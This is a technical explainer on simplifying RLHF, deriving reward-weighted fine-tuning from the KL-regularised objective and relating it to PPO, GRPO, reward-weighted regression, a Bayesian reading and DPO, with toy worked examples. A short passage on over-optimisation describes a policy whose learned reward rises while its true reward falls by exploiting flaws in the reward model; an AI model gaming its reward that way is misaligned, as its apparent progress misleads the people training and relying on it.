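# Reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning as a simplification of RLHF, and its relation to DPO and later methods

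## What is RLHF, and why simplify it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the second model scores highly. RLHF turned general text predictors into assistants that follow instructions. But it can require keeping up to four models in memory, and it constantly needs newly generated text, so researchers have looked for less demanding substitutes, of which two families stand out. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and its relatives train directly on the human comparisons. Reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate existing responses, giving more weight to good ones than to bad ones.

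### From demonstrations to a reward model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. It works one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the response is the product of its token probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a policy and usually written π, so the literature writes the model as π_θ(y|x), where θ are its adjustable parameters.

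The later formulas are easier to follow with a toy example in which one prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. Before RLHF, the model gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the most likely response has the lowest reward. These numbers are arbitrary. The label "own calculation" marks results derived from them, or from simple arithmetic on published figures, to distinguish them from published results.

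*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the classic three-step procedure. The OpenAI team started from GPT-3, a model that predicts internet text, and hired about 40 contractors. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 13,000 prompts and demonstration responses. Training lowered the loss −log π_θ(y|x), which raises the probability of each demonstration. This loss weights every demonstration equally and includes no bad responses. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), demonstrations usually cost more to collect than comparisons, and models that stop at SFT generally do worse than models that go on to RLHF.

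For the second step the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking breaks up into preference pairs, each with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. To turn pairs into scores, RLHF normally assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one response depends only on the difference between two rewards:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

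In the toy case, people would prefer C to B 73% of the time and C to A 88% of the time (own calculation). The reward model r(x, y) is a language model that outputs a single number, and it is trained to minimise −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the collected pairs. A label that puts C above A gives a loss of 0.13, while the less likely label, A above C, gives a loss of 2.13 (own calculation).

The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes nothing. Assigning one score to each response also imposes a consistent order, which a group's preferences may not have. Zeng and colleagues give an example of three people who each rank three responses consistently, but whose majority prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Even without such cycles, the scores are rough. Ouyang and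 colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside the training group with about 70% accuracy.

### The objective

The third step trains the policy to earn a high reward without drifting far from where it began. The starting model, normally the SFT model, stays frozen as the reference policy π_ref. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the drift:

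KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

KL(π_θ‖π_ref) is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π_θ gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under π_ref. The order of the arguments matters. If the toy policy changes to give C every time, KL(π_θ‖π_ref) is log 5, or 1.61, but KL(π_ref‖π_θ) is infinite, because π_θ now gives zero probability to responses that π_ref often gives (own calculation). Zeng and colleagues show that SFT minimises a KL divergence averaged over the demonstrators' responses. The RLHF penalty is averaged over the policy's own responses. Authors disagree about which order to call "forward" and which "reverse", so it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name.

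For each prompt, the RLHF objective is then to maximise

E_{y∼π_θ}[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ‖π_ref),

where the first term is the average reward of the policy's responses and β sets the price of drift. Three candidate policies show the trade (own calculation):

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward | KL from reference | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (reference) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
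| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.27 | 1.03 | 1.27 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 1.84 |

At β = 1, the moderate shift scores highest of the three policies, and the all-C policy scores below the unchanged reference. At β = 0.1, the reward term dominates, so the all-C policy scores highest.

### How PPO and GRPO optimise it

With only three responses, we can calculate the objective by hand. A real model has far too many possible responses, so training estimates the average from samples. The basic method is the policy gradient, which samples a response and raises or lowers its log-probability in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward minus the expected reward for that prompt. In the toy case, the expected reward under the reference policy is 0.7, so the advantages of A, B and C are −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3 (own calculation).

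Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) makes these pushes safer. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it with experiments on simulated robots and Atari games. In RLHF, each round of PPO samples a batch of responses, scores them, estimates advantages and takes one or more gradient steps. For every token, PPO tracks the ratio between its current probability and its probability at the time of sampling. Once a token with a positive advantage has become, say, 20% more likely, raising its probability further no longer improves the objective in that round. If C were a single token, the push on it would stop when its probability rose from 0.20 to 0.24 (own calculation). A PPO run keeps four models in memory: the policy, the frozen reference, the reward model, and a value model (or critic) that predicts the expected reward from each point in the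 response. The value model is trained alongside the policy and is often about as large, but it can be smaller. Ouyang and colleagues used only 6-billion-parameter reward models and initialized their value models from them, even when the policy had 175 billion parameters.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, removes the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. A group with one each of A, B and C would get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 (own calculation). This leaves at most three models in memory: the policy, the reference and the reward model. For mathematics or code, an automatic checker can replace the reward model. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) also removes the need for a reference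 by omitting the KL term, as an earlier GRPO variant did, partly to save memory. GRPO uses less memory but needs more samples. The *DeepSeekMath* run drew 64 responses per question, so one pass through its set of about 144,000 questions would take about 9.2 million responses (own calculation). When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

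### Why sampling is expensive

Generating text is slow because each new token depends on the ones before it. The hardware must produce tokens one at a time and load the model's weights from memory for each one, so memory bandwidth limits the speed, as *SortedRL* (2026) explains. SFT avoids this bottleneck because it trains on finished responses, whose tokens the hardware can process in parallel.

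A few long responses can also hold up a training step. In one step that *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports for Llama 3.1 8B, 99% of the responses finished within 30 seconds and the last one took about 123, so stragglers accounted for roughly three quarters of the wait (own calculation). Each update changes the policy, so the next step needs new responses. According to *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026), standard practice is to discard the old ones.

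*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports that sampling took 49% of the time of an average training step in its own base measurements and 58% with longer chains of reasoning. Earlier studies it cites report 70%, 85% and more than 90%. These figures come from training on reasoning tasks, where responses are long. The 49% figure comes from shorter, production-style responses, which are closer to what an ordinary chat assistant writes, so it is probably the better guide to how much time RLHF could save by not sampling.

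Offline training is therefore attractive. It uses a fixed set of responses from people, other models, or an earlier version of the policy, while online training samples responses from the model as it changes. SFT is offline, and PPO and GRPO are online, though the distinction is not strict. If PPO takes several steps on one batch, the later steps use responses from a slightly outdated policy, a gap that Gholipour and colleagues call policy lag. PPO corrects for this gap with its probability ratio, which is an importance weight, a factor that lets data from one distribution stand in for data from another. The gap is larger in offline methods because their responses are not updated as the policy changes.

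### Over-fitting, over-optimisation and instability

Cost is one reason to simplify RLHF. The other is that RLHF and its substitutes can go wrong, and the literature describes these failures imprecisely. For instance, *RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists "over-fitting and training instability" together as the remaining problems of DPO. These are separate failures, and over-optimisation is a third.

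A model over-fits when it fits its training examples at the expense of new prompts, which shows up as a gap between its results on training data and on held-out data. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset, each response appeared in several separate updates, and their reward model over-fitted within a single pass. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same update. Their SFT models also over-fitted after one pass, as measured by held-out loss, but they trained for 16 passes because reward scores and human ratings kept improving. A rise in held-out loss is therefore weak evidence that a model's responses have got worse.

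Over-optimisation stems from a flaw in the reward being optimised. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the learned reward from the unknown true reward it stands in for. A policy over-optimises when its learned reward keeps rising while its true reward falls. Testing on held-out prompts doesn't reveal the problem if the same faulty reward model scores the responses, so detecting it takes human judges or some other independent measure. The usual remedy is the KL penalty, which Ouyang and colleagues added for this purpose.

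Training is unstable when quality swings widely or collapses during a run, or when different random seeds give very different results. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO with and without its safeguards on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three seeds each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping the ratio at 20% gave an average of 0.82. With neither clipping nor a KL penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than random, mainly because of a very bad result on one task. It is debatable how far this applies to language models. Zeng and colleagues cite work arguing that gradients in language-model fine-tuning are well behaved enough to make PPO's safeguards unnecessary. But instability does occur with language models. Ouyang and colleagues used a small reward model partly because training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

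Over-optimisation, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward, and unstable training can each occur without the other. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, therefore distinguish between their remedies. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the initial model to guard against over-optimisation, while clipping keeps it close to its own most recent version to guard against instability. Slow training is a separate problem. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write.

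### Two routes to a simpler method

The first route, DPO, trains the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling. It can do this because the best policy for the RLHF objective has an exact formula that links each response's reward to its probability. In the toy case, DPO would take a record such as "C preferred to A" and raise the probability of C relative to that of A.

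The second route keeps the reward model but drops most of the reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* compares SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO by writing the gradient of each as a sum of log-probability gradients with different coefficients. In SFT the coefficient is always 1, while in PPO and GRPO it depends on the advantage and can be negative. Reward-weighted SFT is in between, with nonnegative coefficients that rise with the reward, so training imitates C strongly, B less and A least. The responses can come from a fixed dataset, as with Du and colleagues, or from the current policy, as with He and colleagues. Using the current policy keeps the loss simple but still requires sampling responses during training.

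## How does the RLHF objective become reward-weighted fine-tuning?

The policy that maximises the RLHF objective has an exact formula. PPO approaches this policy through repeated sampling, while reward-weighted SFT starts from the formula. The derivation first rewrites the RLHF objective as a KL divergence between the trained policy and the optimal one, which leaves the objective equivalent. It then swaps the two policies in the divergence, which can change which policy training favours.

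### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, the reward and the KL penalty are both averages over the policy's responses, so they fit under one sum:

E_{y∼π_θ}[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = −β Σ_y π_θ(y|x) log [π_θ(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))].

The right-hand side would be a KL divergence if the terms π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) added up to one. They generally don't, so we divide them by their sum, the partition function Z(x):

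Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Substituting Z(x)π*(y|x) into the sum gives

RLHF objective = −β KL(π_θ‖π*) + β log Z(x).

The last term does not depend on the policy being trained. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments agree, so π* is the only optimal policy and β log Z(x) is the highest value the objective can reach. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result this way for any β. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* that maximising the RLHF objective is the same as minimising KL(π_θ‖π*), here called the reverse KL.

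In the toy example, the formula takes only a few multiplications (own calculation):

| Response | π_ref | Reward | exp(r) | π_ref × exp(r) | π*, β = 1 | π*, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.179 | 0.037 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.292 | 0.163 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.801 |

At β = 1 the products add up to Z = 2.793, so the maximum score is log 2.793, or 1.027. The policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 scored 1.025 in the earlier comparison, near the maximum, because it is almost identical to π*. The all-C policy scored 0.39, and its 0.64 shortfall from the maximum equals its reverse KL from π*. At β = 0.1, π* gives C a probability above 99.99% (own calculation).

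As with the Bradley–Terry model, adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies Z(x) and all the products by the same factor.

The formula does not directly give a usable policy for a real model. Computing Z(x) would require scoring every possible response, and the formula gives probabilities for whole responses, not a way to generate them token by token. Training therefore still has to fit π_θ to π*.

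### Reversing the divergence

The reverse KL is an average over the policy's own responses, which is why PPO must keep sampling as the policy changes. The forward KL, KL(π*‖π_θ), is an average over the responses of π*, which stays fixed:

KL(π*‖π_θ) = Σ_y π*(y|x) log π*(y|x) − Σ_y π*(y|x) log π_θ(y|x).

The first sum does not contain θ, so training can ignore it. What remains to be minimised is

−E_{y∼π*}[log π_θ(y|x)].

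This is the ordinary SFT loss, with π* as the demonstrator. The difficulty is that π* has not written any demonstrations. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), on training models to reason in more varied ways, calls sampling from such a target intractable. Importance sampling gets round this by using responses from π_ref and correcting for the difference. Multiplying and dividing each term by π_ref(y|x) turns the loss into

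−E_{y∼π_ref}[(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) log π_θ(y|x)].

In the ratio π*/π_ref the reference probabilities cancel, leaving only the reward and the partition function:

−E_{y∼π_ref}[(exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x)) log π_θ(y|x)].

This is the reward-weighted SFT loss. Du and colleagues base their method, Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR), on it and estimate Z(x) from each training batch. *Learning When to Think* (2026) follows the same steps for a model that handles images as well as text.

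At β = 1, the weights in the toy example are 0.358 for A, 0.973 for B and 2.645 for C (own calculation). If the reference policy generates 1,000 responses in exact proportion to its probabilities, the 500 copies of A count as 179 after weighting, the 300 copies of B as 292 and the 200 copies of C as 529. The total is still 1,000, but the proportions now match π*.

Response A has a positive weight, but training makes it less likely because probabilities must add up to one and the stronger push on C takes probability away from A. If the model can adjust a separate logit for each response, the average push on that logit is π*(y|x) − π_θ(y|x). At the start, this is −0.321 for A, −0.008 for B and 0.329 for C. The gradient of the RLHF objective gives −0.35, 0.09 and 0.26 (own calculation). Both losses lead to the same policy here, but the first step of reward-weighted fine-tuning lowers B's logit,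 while the first step of RLHF raises it.

The derivation also assumes that the responses come from π_ref, but many fixed datasets contain responses from other models or from people. If a dataset held A, B and C in equal numbers, the same reward weights at β = 1 would train the model towards probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 instead of π* (own calculation). Those probabilities are the optimal policy when the KL penalty is measured from the dataset's distribution instead of π_ref. Multiplying each reward weight by an importance weight, the response's probability under π_ref divided by its probability under the dataset's distribution, would correct this, but the dataset's probabilities are often unknown. They are known when the current policy generates the responses, and He and colleagues include such a ratio, raised to an adjustable power, in their weights.

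### What the reversal costs

The forward and reverse KL are both zero when π_θ equals π*, so they have the same minimum if the model family contains π*. Otherwise, training can only approximate π*, and the direction of the KL affects which approximation it finds.

Take the prompt "Name a capital city and its country", and suppose that π* gives the correct answers "Paris, France" and "Tokyo, Japan" a probability of 0.48 each, and two mismatched answers 0.02 each. A model that chooses the country after seeing the city can match this exactly. Now restrict the model so that it must choose the city and the country independently. The best it can do then depends on the divergence (own calculation):

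| Response | π* | Minimum of forward KL | Minimum of reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, France | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.891 |
| Tokyo, Japan | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.003 |
| Paris, Japan | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.053 |
| Tokyo, France | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.053 |

Minimizing the forward KL keeps both correct answers, but half of the responses are wrong. Minimizing the reverse KL gives a correct answer 89% of the time, almost always the same one. A symmetric solution that favours Tokyo does equally well, so the starting point or chance would determine which one training reaches.

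The asymmetry comes from how each divergence treats a neglected response. *TMPO* (2026), on aligning diffusion models, points out that the forward KL goes to infinity as the policy's probability of a response in the target goes to zero, while a response that the policy never gives contributes nothing to the reverse KL. The reverse KL still penalises the neglect indirectly, because the lost probability moves to other responses, which then have more than their share. *TMPO* therefore goes too far in concluding that a policy can collapse onto one good answer "without penalty", although the penalty does level off. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) gives a formula for the forward KL when a policy neglects a whole group of responses, and the same calculation works for the reverse KL. If a policy cuts a group's share from 50% to 1% but otherwise matches π*, the forward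 KL is 1.61 and the reverse KL is 0.64. If it cuts the share to 0.01%, the forward KL rises to 3.91, while the reverse KL reaches only 0.69 (own calculation).

*TMPO* also uses Pinsker's inequality to guarantee diversity: if the forward KL is below δ, no response's probability differs from its target by more than √(δ/2). The same bound holds for the reverse KL, so it is not a reason to prefer the forward KL. In practice, the two directions differ only when the divergence stays well above zero.

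Researchers disagree about which approximation is better. Ji and colleagues favour the reverse KL because it concentrates on the main peaks of π*, whereas the forward KL can put probability between peaks, where π* has little. *Beyond Mode Collapse* favours the forward KL because models trained with reinforcement learning tend to produce less varied solutions. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) treats the choice as a trade-off between diversity and precision, and uses a family of divergences that interpolates between the forward and reverse KL.

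The direction of the KL can't fully explain the lost variety. At β = 0.1 the toy π* gives C almost every time, so a perfect forward-KL fit would be just as repetitive. The capital-city example also doesn't show how large the effect is in practice, because language models choose each token based on the earlier ones, which makes them far more flexible than the restricted model. They still use one set of parameters for all prompts and train on limited data, so they are unlikely to match π* exactly, and experiments are needed to measure how much the direction matters.

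### The same result from expectation–maximisation

Reward-weighted training is older than RLHF, and it came from a different argument. That argument begins with Jensen's inequality, which implies that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. For any policy π and any other distribution q over responses,

log E_{y∼π}[exp(r(x, y)/β)] = log Σ_y q(y|x) [π(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / q(y|x)]

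≥ Σ_y q(y|x) log [π(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / q(y|x)]

= E_{y∼q}[r(x, y)]/β − KL(q‖π).

When π = π_ref, the left-hand side becomes log Z(x), and the last line becomes the RLHF objective for the policy q, divided by β. The RLHF objective is therefore a lower bound on β log Z(x), and the gap between them is β KL(q‖π*), by the identity for π*.

Expectation–maximisation (EM) is a standard statistical procedure that raises a bound of this kind by adjusting its two distributions in turn:

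1. The E-step holds π fixed and chooses the best q, which is proportional to π(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). If π is the reference policy, q is π*.
2. The M-step holds q fixed and chooses the best π. Only E_{y∼q}[log π(y|x)] depends on π, so this step is SFT on responses from q, or equivalently reward-weighted SFT on responses from the old policy.

The two directions of KL divergence therefore correspond to the E-step and M-step of one procedure. RLHF with PPO trains a neural network to approximate q in the E-step, while reward-weighted SFT takes q from the formula and trains a network to match it in the M-step.

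A round of EM never lowers the average of exp(r/β). In the toy example at β = 1, one round raises it from 2.79 to 4.88. A second round would start from π* and arrive at the policy that is optimal for β = 0.5 (own calculation). Repeated rounds therefore weaken the constraint that keeps the policy close to the original reference, unless the method restores it.

### From robot control to weighted fine-tuning

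Dayan and Hinton (1997) connected EM to reward in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*. They showed that, under certain conditions, Hinton's earlier relative payoff procedure must increase the average reward even when it changes the parameters by a large amount. Gradient methods usually need small steps for a similar guarantee.

The basic update multiplies each response's probability by its reward and divides by the average reward. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) derives this update for general decision problems and shows why it raises the average reward. For a single decision, the new average is E[r²]/E[r]. This exceeds the old average, E[r], by Var(r)/E[r], so the average rises whenever the rewards vary.

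The update needs positive rewards. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the toy policy would never give A again after one round, because A's probability would be multiplied by zero. Adding 1 to each reward prevents this, but the probabilities become 0.294, 0.353 and 0.353, which makes B and C equally likely (own calculation). The result therefore depends on the constant we add, and that choice is arbitrary because a reward model has no natural zero. Exponential weights avoid both problems because they are always positive and a constant added to every reward cancels when we divide by Z(x).

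Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, applied the idea to robot arms and named it reward-weighted regression (RWR). Their policy predicts a motor command as a weighted sum of features of the arm's state, plus random noise for exploration. With this policy, the M-step is a weighted least-squares regression, which has a closed-form solution and gives more weight to commands that earned more reward. The commands were sampled from the old policy, so the weights contain only the transformed rewards, as in the cancellation of π_ref above.

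Peters and Schaal transformed each reward r into τ exp(−τr) and adjusted τ during training. As printed, this formula gives more weight to a smaller r, so r must be a cost, as it is in their one-dimensional illustration. Adjusting τ made learning about four times as fast in that illustration. On a simulated arm with three joints, about two hours of training produced commands almost identical to the analytical optimum. A seven-joint arm trained for about six hours and followed its path nearly as well, but its commands were further from the optimum.

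They required the transformation to be monotonic and expected it to leave the best policy unchanged. Štrupl and colleagues show that it can change the best policy, for example when rewards are random. A guaranteed reward of 1 has a higher average than an even chance of 0 or 1.8, but after exponentiation the gamble averages 3.52 and the guaranteed reward only 2.72 (own calculation). For a single prompt, this problem does not arise if the reward model always gives the same response the same score, because exponentiation keeps the scores in order. It could arise if the scores are noisy.

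For their own convergence proof, Štrupl and colleagues therefore allow only linear transformations. They prove that repeated RWR reaches the highest possible expected reward if the policy can represent any distribution, an ideal condition that excludes neural networks. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on their result that the RWR update is equivalent to success conditioning, which trains a policy on its successful attempts. It adds explicit bounds on the number of rounds needed, whereas the earlier convergence rate held only after an unspecified number of rounds.

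If the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, reward-weighting means discarding the wrong responses and running plain SFT on the rest. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) shows that this also raises a lower bound on the average reward. The bound uses the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, where u is the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference policy's. The inequality is exact only at u = 1, so the SFT loss becomes a looser guide to reward as the policy moves away from the reference. Suppose 30% of the reference policy's responses are correct. At the start, the bound (with its constant terms included) and the true average reward are both 0.30. Once the policy gives only correct responses, in their original proportions, the true average is 1, but the bound is 0.66 (own calculation).

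Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) adapted RWR to neural networks in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*. Their method, AWR, replaces the reward in the exponent with the advantage and reuses data from earlier policies. They derive it in the same way as above for language models, but with the policy that generated the data in place of π_ref. They maximise the expected improvement subject to a limit on KL divergence, solve for π* with Lagrange multipliers, and fit the network by minimising the forward KL.

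AWR's gains over RWR were large. Peng and colleagues tested both methods on six standard control tasks, with five random seeds each. AWR scored 5,813 against RWR's 406 on a simulated two-legged walker, and 229 against 185 on a lunar-landing task, the smallest difference. AWR also beat PPO on all six tasks. On a simulated humanoid, though, it scored 4,996, well below the 8,048 of soft actor-critic, a more complicated method. Performance dropped most when Peng and colleagues stopped reusing old data or removed the baseline, the expected reward that AWR subtracts to obtain the advantage.

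The baseline matters because AWR's final loss leaves out the partition function, which Peng and colleagues include in their formula for π*. In that exact formula, a constant added to the rewards cancels. Leaving out the partition function would be harmless if the policy could fit every situation separately, but when situations share parameters, it affects how much each one counts. Suppose two prompts have the same spread of rewards, but the rewards for one are 5 points higher. At β = 1 and without a partition function or baseline, the responses to that prompt would get 148 times as much weight (own calculation).

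Subtracting a baseline removes this difference in level, but it does not fully replace dividing by Z(x). With exponentiated advantages, the average weight in the toy example is 1.39 at β = 1 and 3.36 at β = 0.5 (own calculation). Dividing by Z(x) would make it exactly 1 in both cases. Prompts whose rewards vary more therefore still count for more. Peng and colleagues also cap the weights, because very large ones can make gradients explode.

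AWR also worked offline, on fixed datasets of a million time steps, where it learned policies that matched or outperformed the ones that had generated the data. Peng and colleagues describe this use as a form of imitation that favours actions with higher advantages, which is close to what reward-weighted SFT does with a fixed set of responses. However, the experiments tested the control of simulated bodies, not text generation.

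### The optimal policy as a Bayesian posterior

Bayes' rule also updates a belief by multiplying a starting probability by a factor and then rescaling. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets π* as the posterior of such an update, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward. Halving β squares the evidence factor, which has the same effect as counting the same evidence twice. RLHF is then a form of variational inference, which searches a family of manageable distributions for the one closest to the posterior.

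Korbak and colleagues assume that rewards are never positive, so that exp(r) lies between 0 and 1 and can be treated as the probability that a response is acceptable. Subtracting 2 from the toy rewards meets this condition without changing π*. At β = 1, A is then acceptable with probability 0.135, B with 0.368 and C with 1. Drawing responses from π_ref and keeping each with its probability of being acceptable would produce samples from π* without any training, but it would discard 62% of the responses drawn (own calculation). With real prompts, where the best responses may be very rare, the discarded share could be far larger.

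On this reading, the KL penalty is more fundamental than a safeguard against a faulty reward. Even with a perfect reward and flawless training, the optimal policy without the penalty puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. They argue that reinforcement learning without a KL term degenerates, while methods that minimise a KL divergence without reinforcement learning work well. One such method, which minimises the forward KL, had achieved results comparable to KL-regularised reinforcement learning. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches π*, not because it maximises reward.

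That conclusion supports reward-weighted SFT, which matches π* without reinforcement learning. But later practice has weakened half of the argument. He et al. cite work that drops the reference penalty in some settings, such as when a program can verify the answers. A narrow set of correct responses may be acceptable for such tasks, but an assistant that gives everyone the same story or advice would be less useful.

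The Bayesian view also separates the choice of a target from the method of approaching it. A policy can fail because the reward defines the wrong target or because training does not get close to the right one. With the same reward model, reference policy and β, PPO and reward-weighted SFT have the same target and differ only in how they approach it, so a flaw in the reward distorts the target for both.

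The Bayesian reading is of limited use for predicting actual training runs. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, and that it helps little in choosing settings such as β. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) proves that reward-weighted SFT is exactly a forward-KL fit to the posterior, but does not claim that practical RLHF algorithms reach it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which applies the Bayesian reading to AI safety, reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at the same KL divergence. In the experiments it cites, the penalty increased the learned reward at a given divergence but did not improve the true reward.

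## How does DPO remove the reward model?

Reward-weighted SFT uses the formula for π* to turn rewards into a target policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) inverts this formula in a few lines of algebra to find the reward for which a given policy would be optimal. DPO then fits this reward to human comparisons by training the policy, which therefore also serves as the reward model.

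### From a policy to its reward

Taking logarithms in the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

In the toy example at β = 1, the log-ratios for A, B and C are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973, and log Z is 1.027. Adding log Z to each log-ratio recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2 (own calculation).

Z(x) is still impossible to compute for a real model, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so β log Z(x) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. Putting the trained policy π_θ in place of π* leaves a quantity that a computer can calculate, the implicit reward:

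r̂_θ(x, y) = β log [π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

The DPO loss is the ordinary reward-model loss with this implicit reward inside it:

−log σ(r̂_θ(x, y_w) − r̂_θ(x, y_l)).

Suppose many people compare C with A, and 88% choose C, as the toy rewards predict. The average loss is lowest when σ(r̂_θ(C) − r̂_θ(A)) is also 0.88, which requires an implicit-reward difference of 2. At β = 1, the fitted policy therefore has π(C)/π(A) = (0.2/0.5) × e² ≈ 2.96, up from 0.4 before training. The optimal policy has the same ratio, 0.529/0.179 (own calculation).

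Rafailov and colleagues prove that an implicit reward is as general as a separate reward model, even though it has to come from a set of probabilities, as long as π_ref gives every response some probability. Rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt are interchangeable, and exactly one reward in each such group has Z(x) = 1, which is the implicit reward. The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses.

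### The gradient as SFT with signed weights

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β σ(r̂_θ(x, y_l) − r̂_θ(x, y_w)) [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)].

The SFT loss has the gradient −∇log π_θ(y|x). A DPO step therefore combines an SFT step on the preferred response with a reversed SFT step on the rejected one, both scaled by the same coefficient. At β = 1 the coefficient starts at 0.5, because the policy still equals the reference. It falls to 0.12 once the preferred response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's, and would be 0.88 if it were 2 lower (own calculation). Training thus concentrates on the pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. An appendix to the paper prints the argument of σ with the opposite sign, which would make the coefficient grow as the pair is fitted, but the main text has the correct sign.

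When people disagree about a pair, their labels push the policy in opposite directions. The average push is β times the gap between the share of people who prefer y_w and the share the policy predicts. For C against A, the gap is 0.38 at the start and zero when the policy predicts 88% (own calculation). With a single label, the push shrinks but never reaches zero, so the policy can over-fit.

When Rafailov and colleagues tried raising the probability of preferred responses and lowering that of rejected ones without the coefficient, the language model could degenerate. Even with the coefficient, the gradient weights the two log-probabilities equally, which doesn't guarantee that the preferred response becomes more likely. The loss depends only on the gap between them, and both can fall in a network that shares parameters.

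### DPO and reward-weighted SFT side by side

| | Reward-weighted SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Single responses, each with a reward | Pairs of responses to one prompt, with a preference label |
| Sign of the weights | Never negative | Positive for the preferred response, negative for the rejected one |
| Weights on fixed data | Stay the same throughout training | Shrink as the policy fits the pair |
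| Z(x) | Needs an estimate or a substitute | Cancels |
| Size of the reward | Sets the weight | Shows only in how often labels agree |
| Role of π_ref | Supplies the responses | Supplies probabilities for the loss |

The clearest loss of information in DPO is the size of the reward. "C preferred to A" and "B preferred to A" start with identical coefficients, although the reward gap between C and A is twice the gap between B and A. DPO can learn this difference only if it sees enough labels, on these or similar pairs, to distinguish 88% agreement from 73%. Reward-weighted SFT weights C more heavily than B from the first step. However, a reward model usually learns its scores from the same kind of comparisons, so the extra detail comes from the model's ability to generalise and includes its errors.

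DPO's result depends less on how the data was sampled. Uncorrected reward-weighted SFT does not reach π* when the dataset contains A, B and C in equal numbers, but DPO trained on equal numbers of all three pairs does, because each pair determines the ratio of its two responses' probabilities, however often it appears (own calculation). This holds only if the policy can fit all the pairs at once.

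Rafailov and colleagues point out that β log Z(x) also acts as a baseline in policy-gradient methods, and that leaving it out can make the gradient noisy. DPO needs neither a baseline nor a value model to estimate one.

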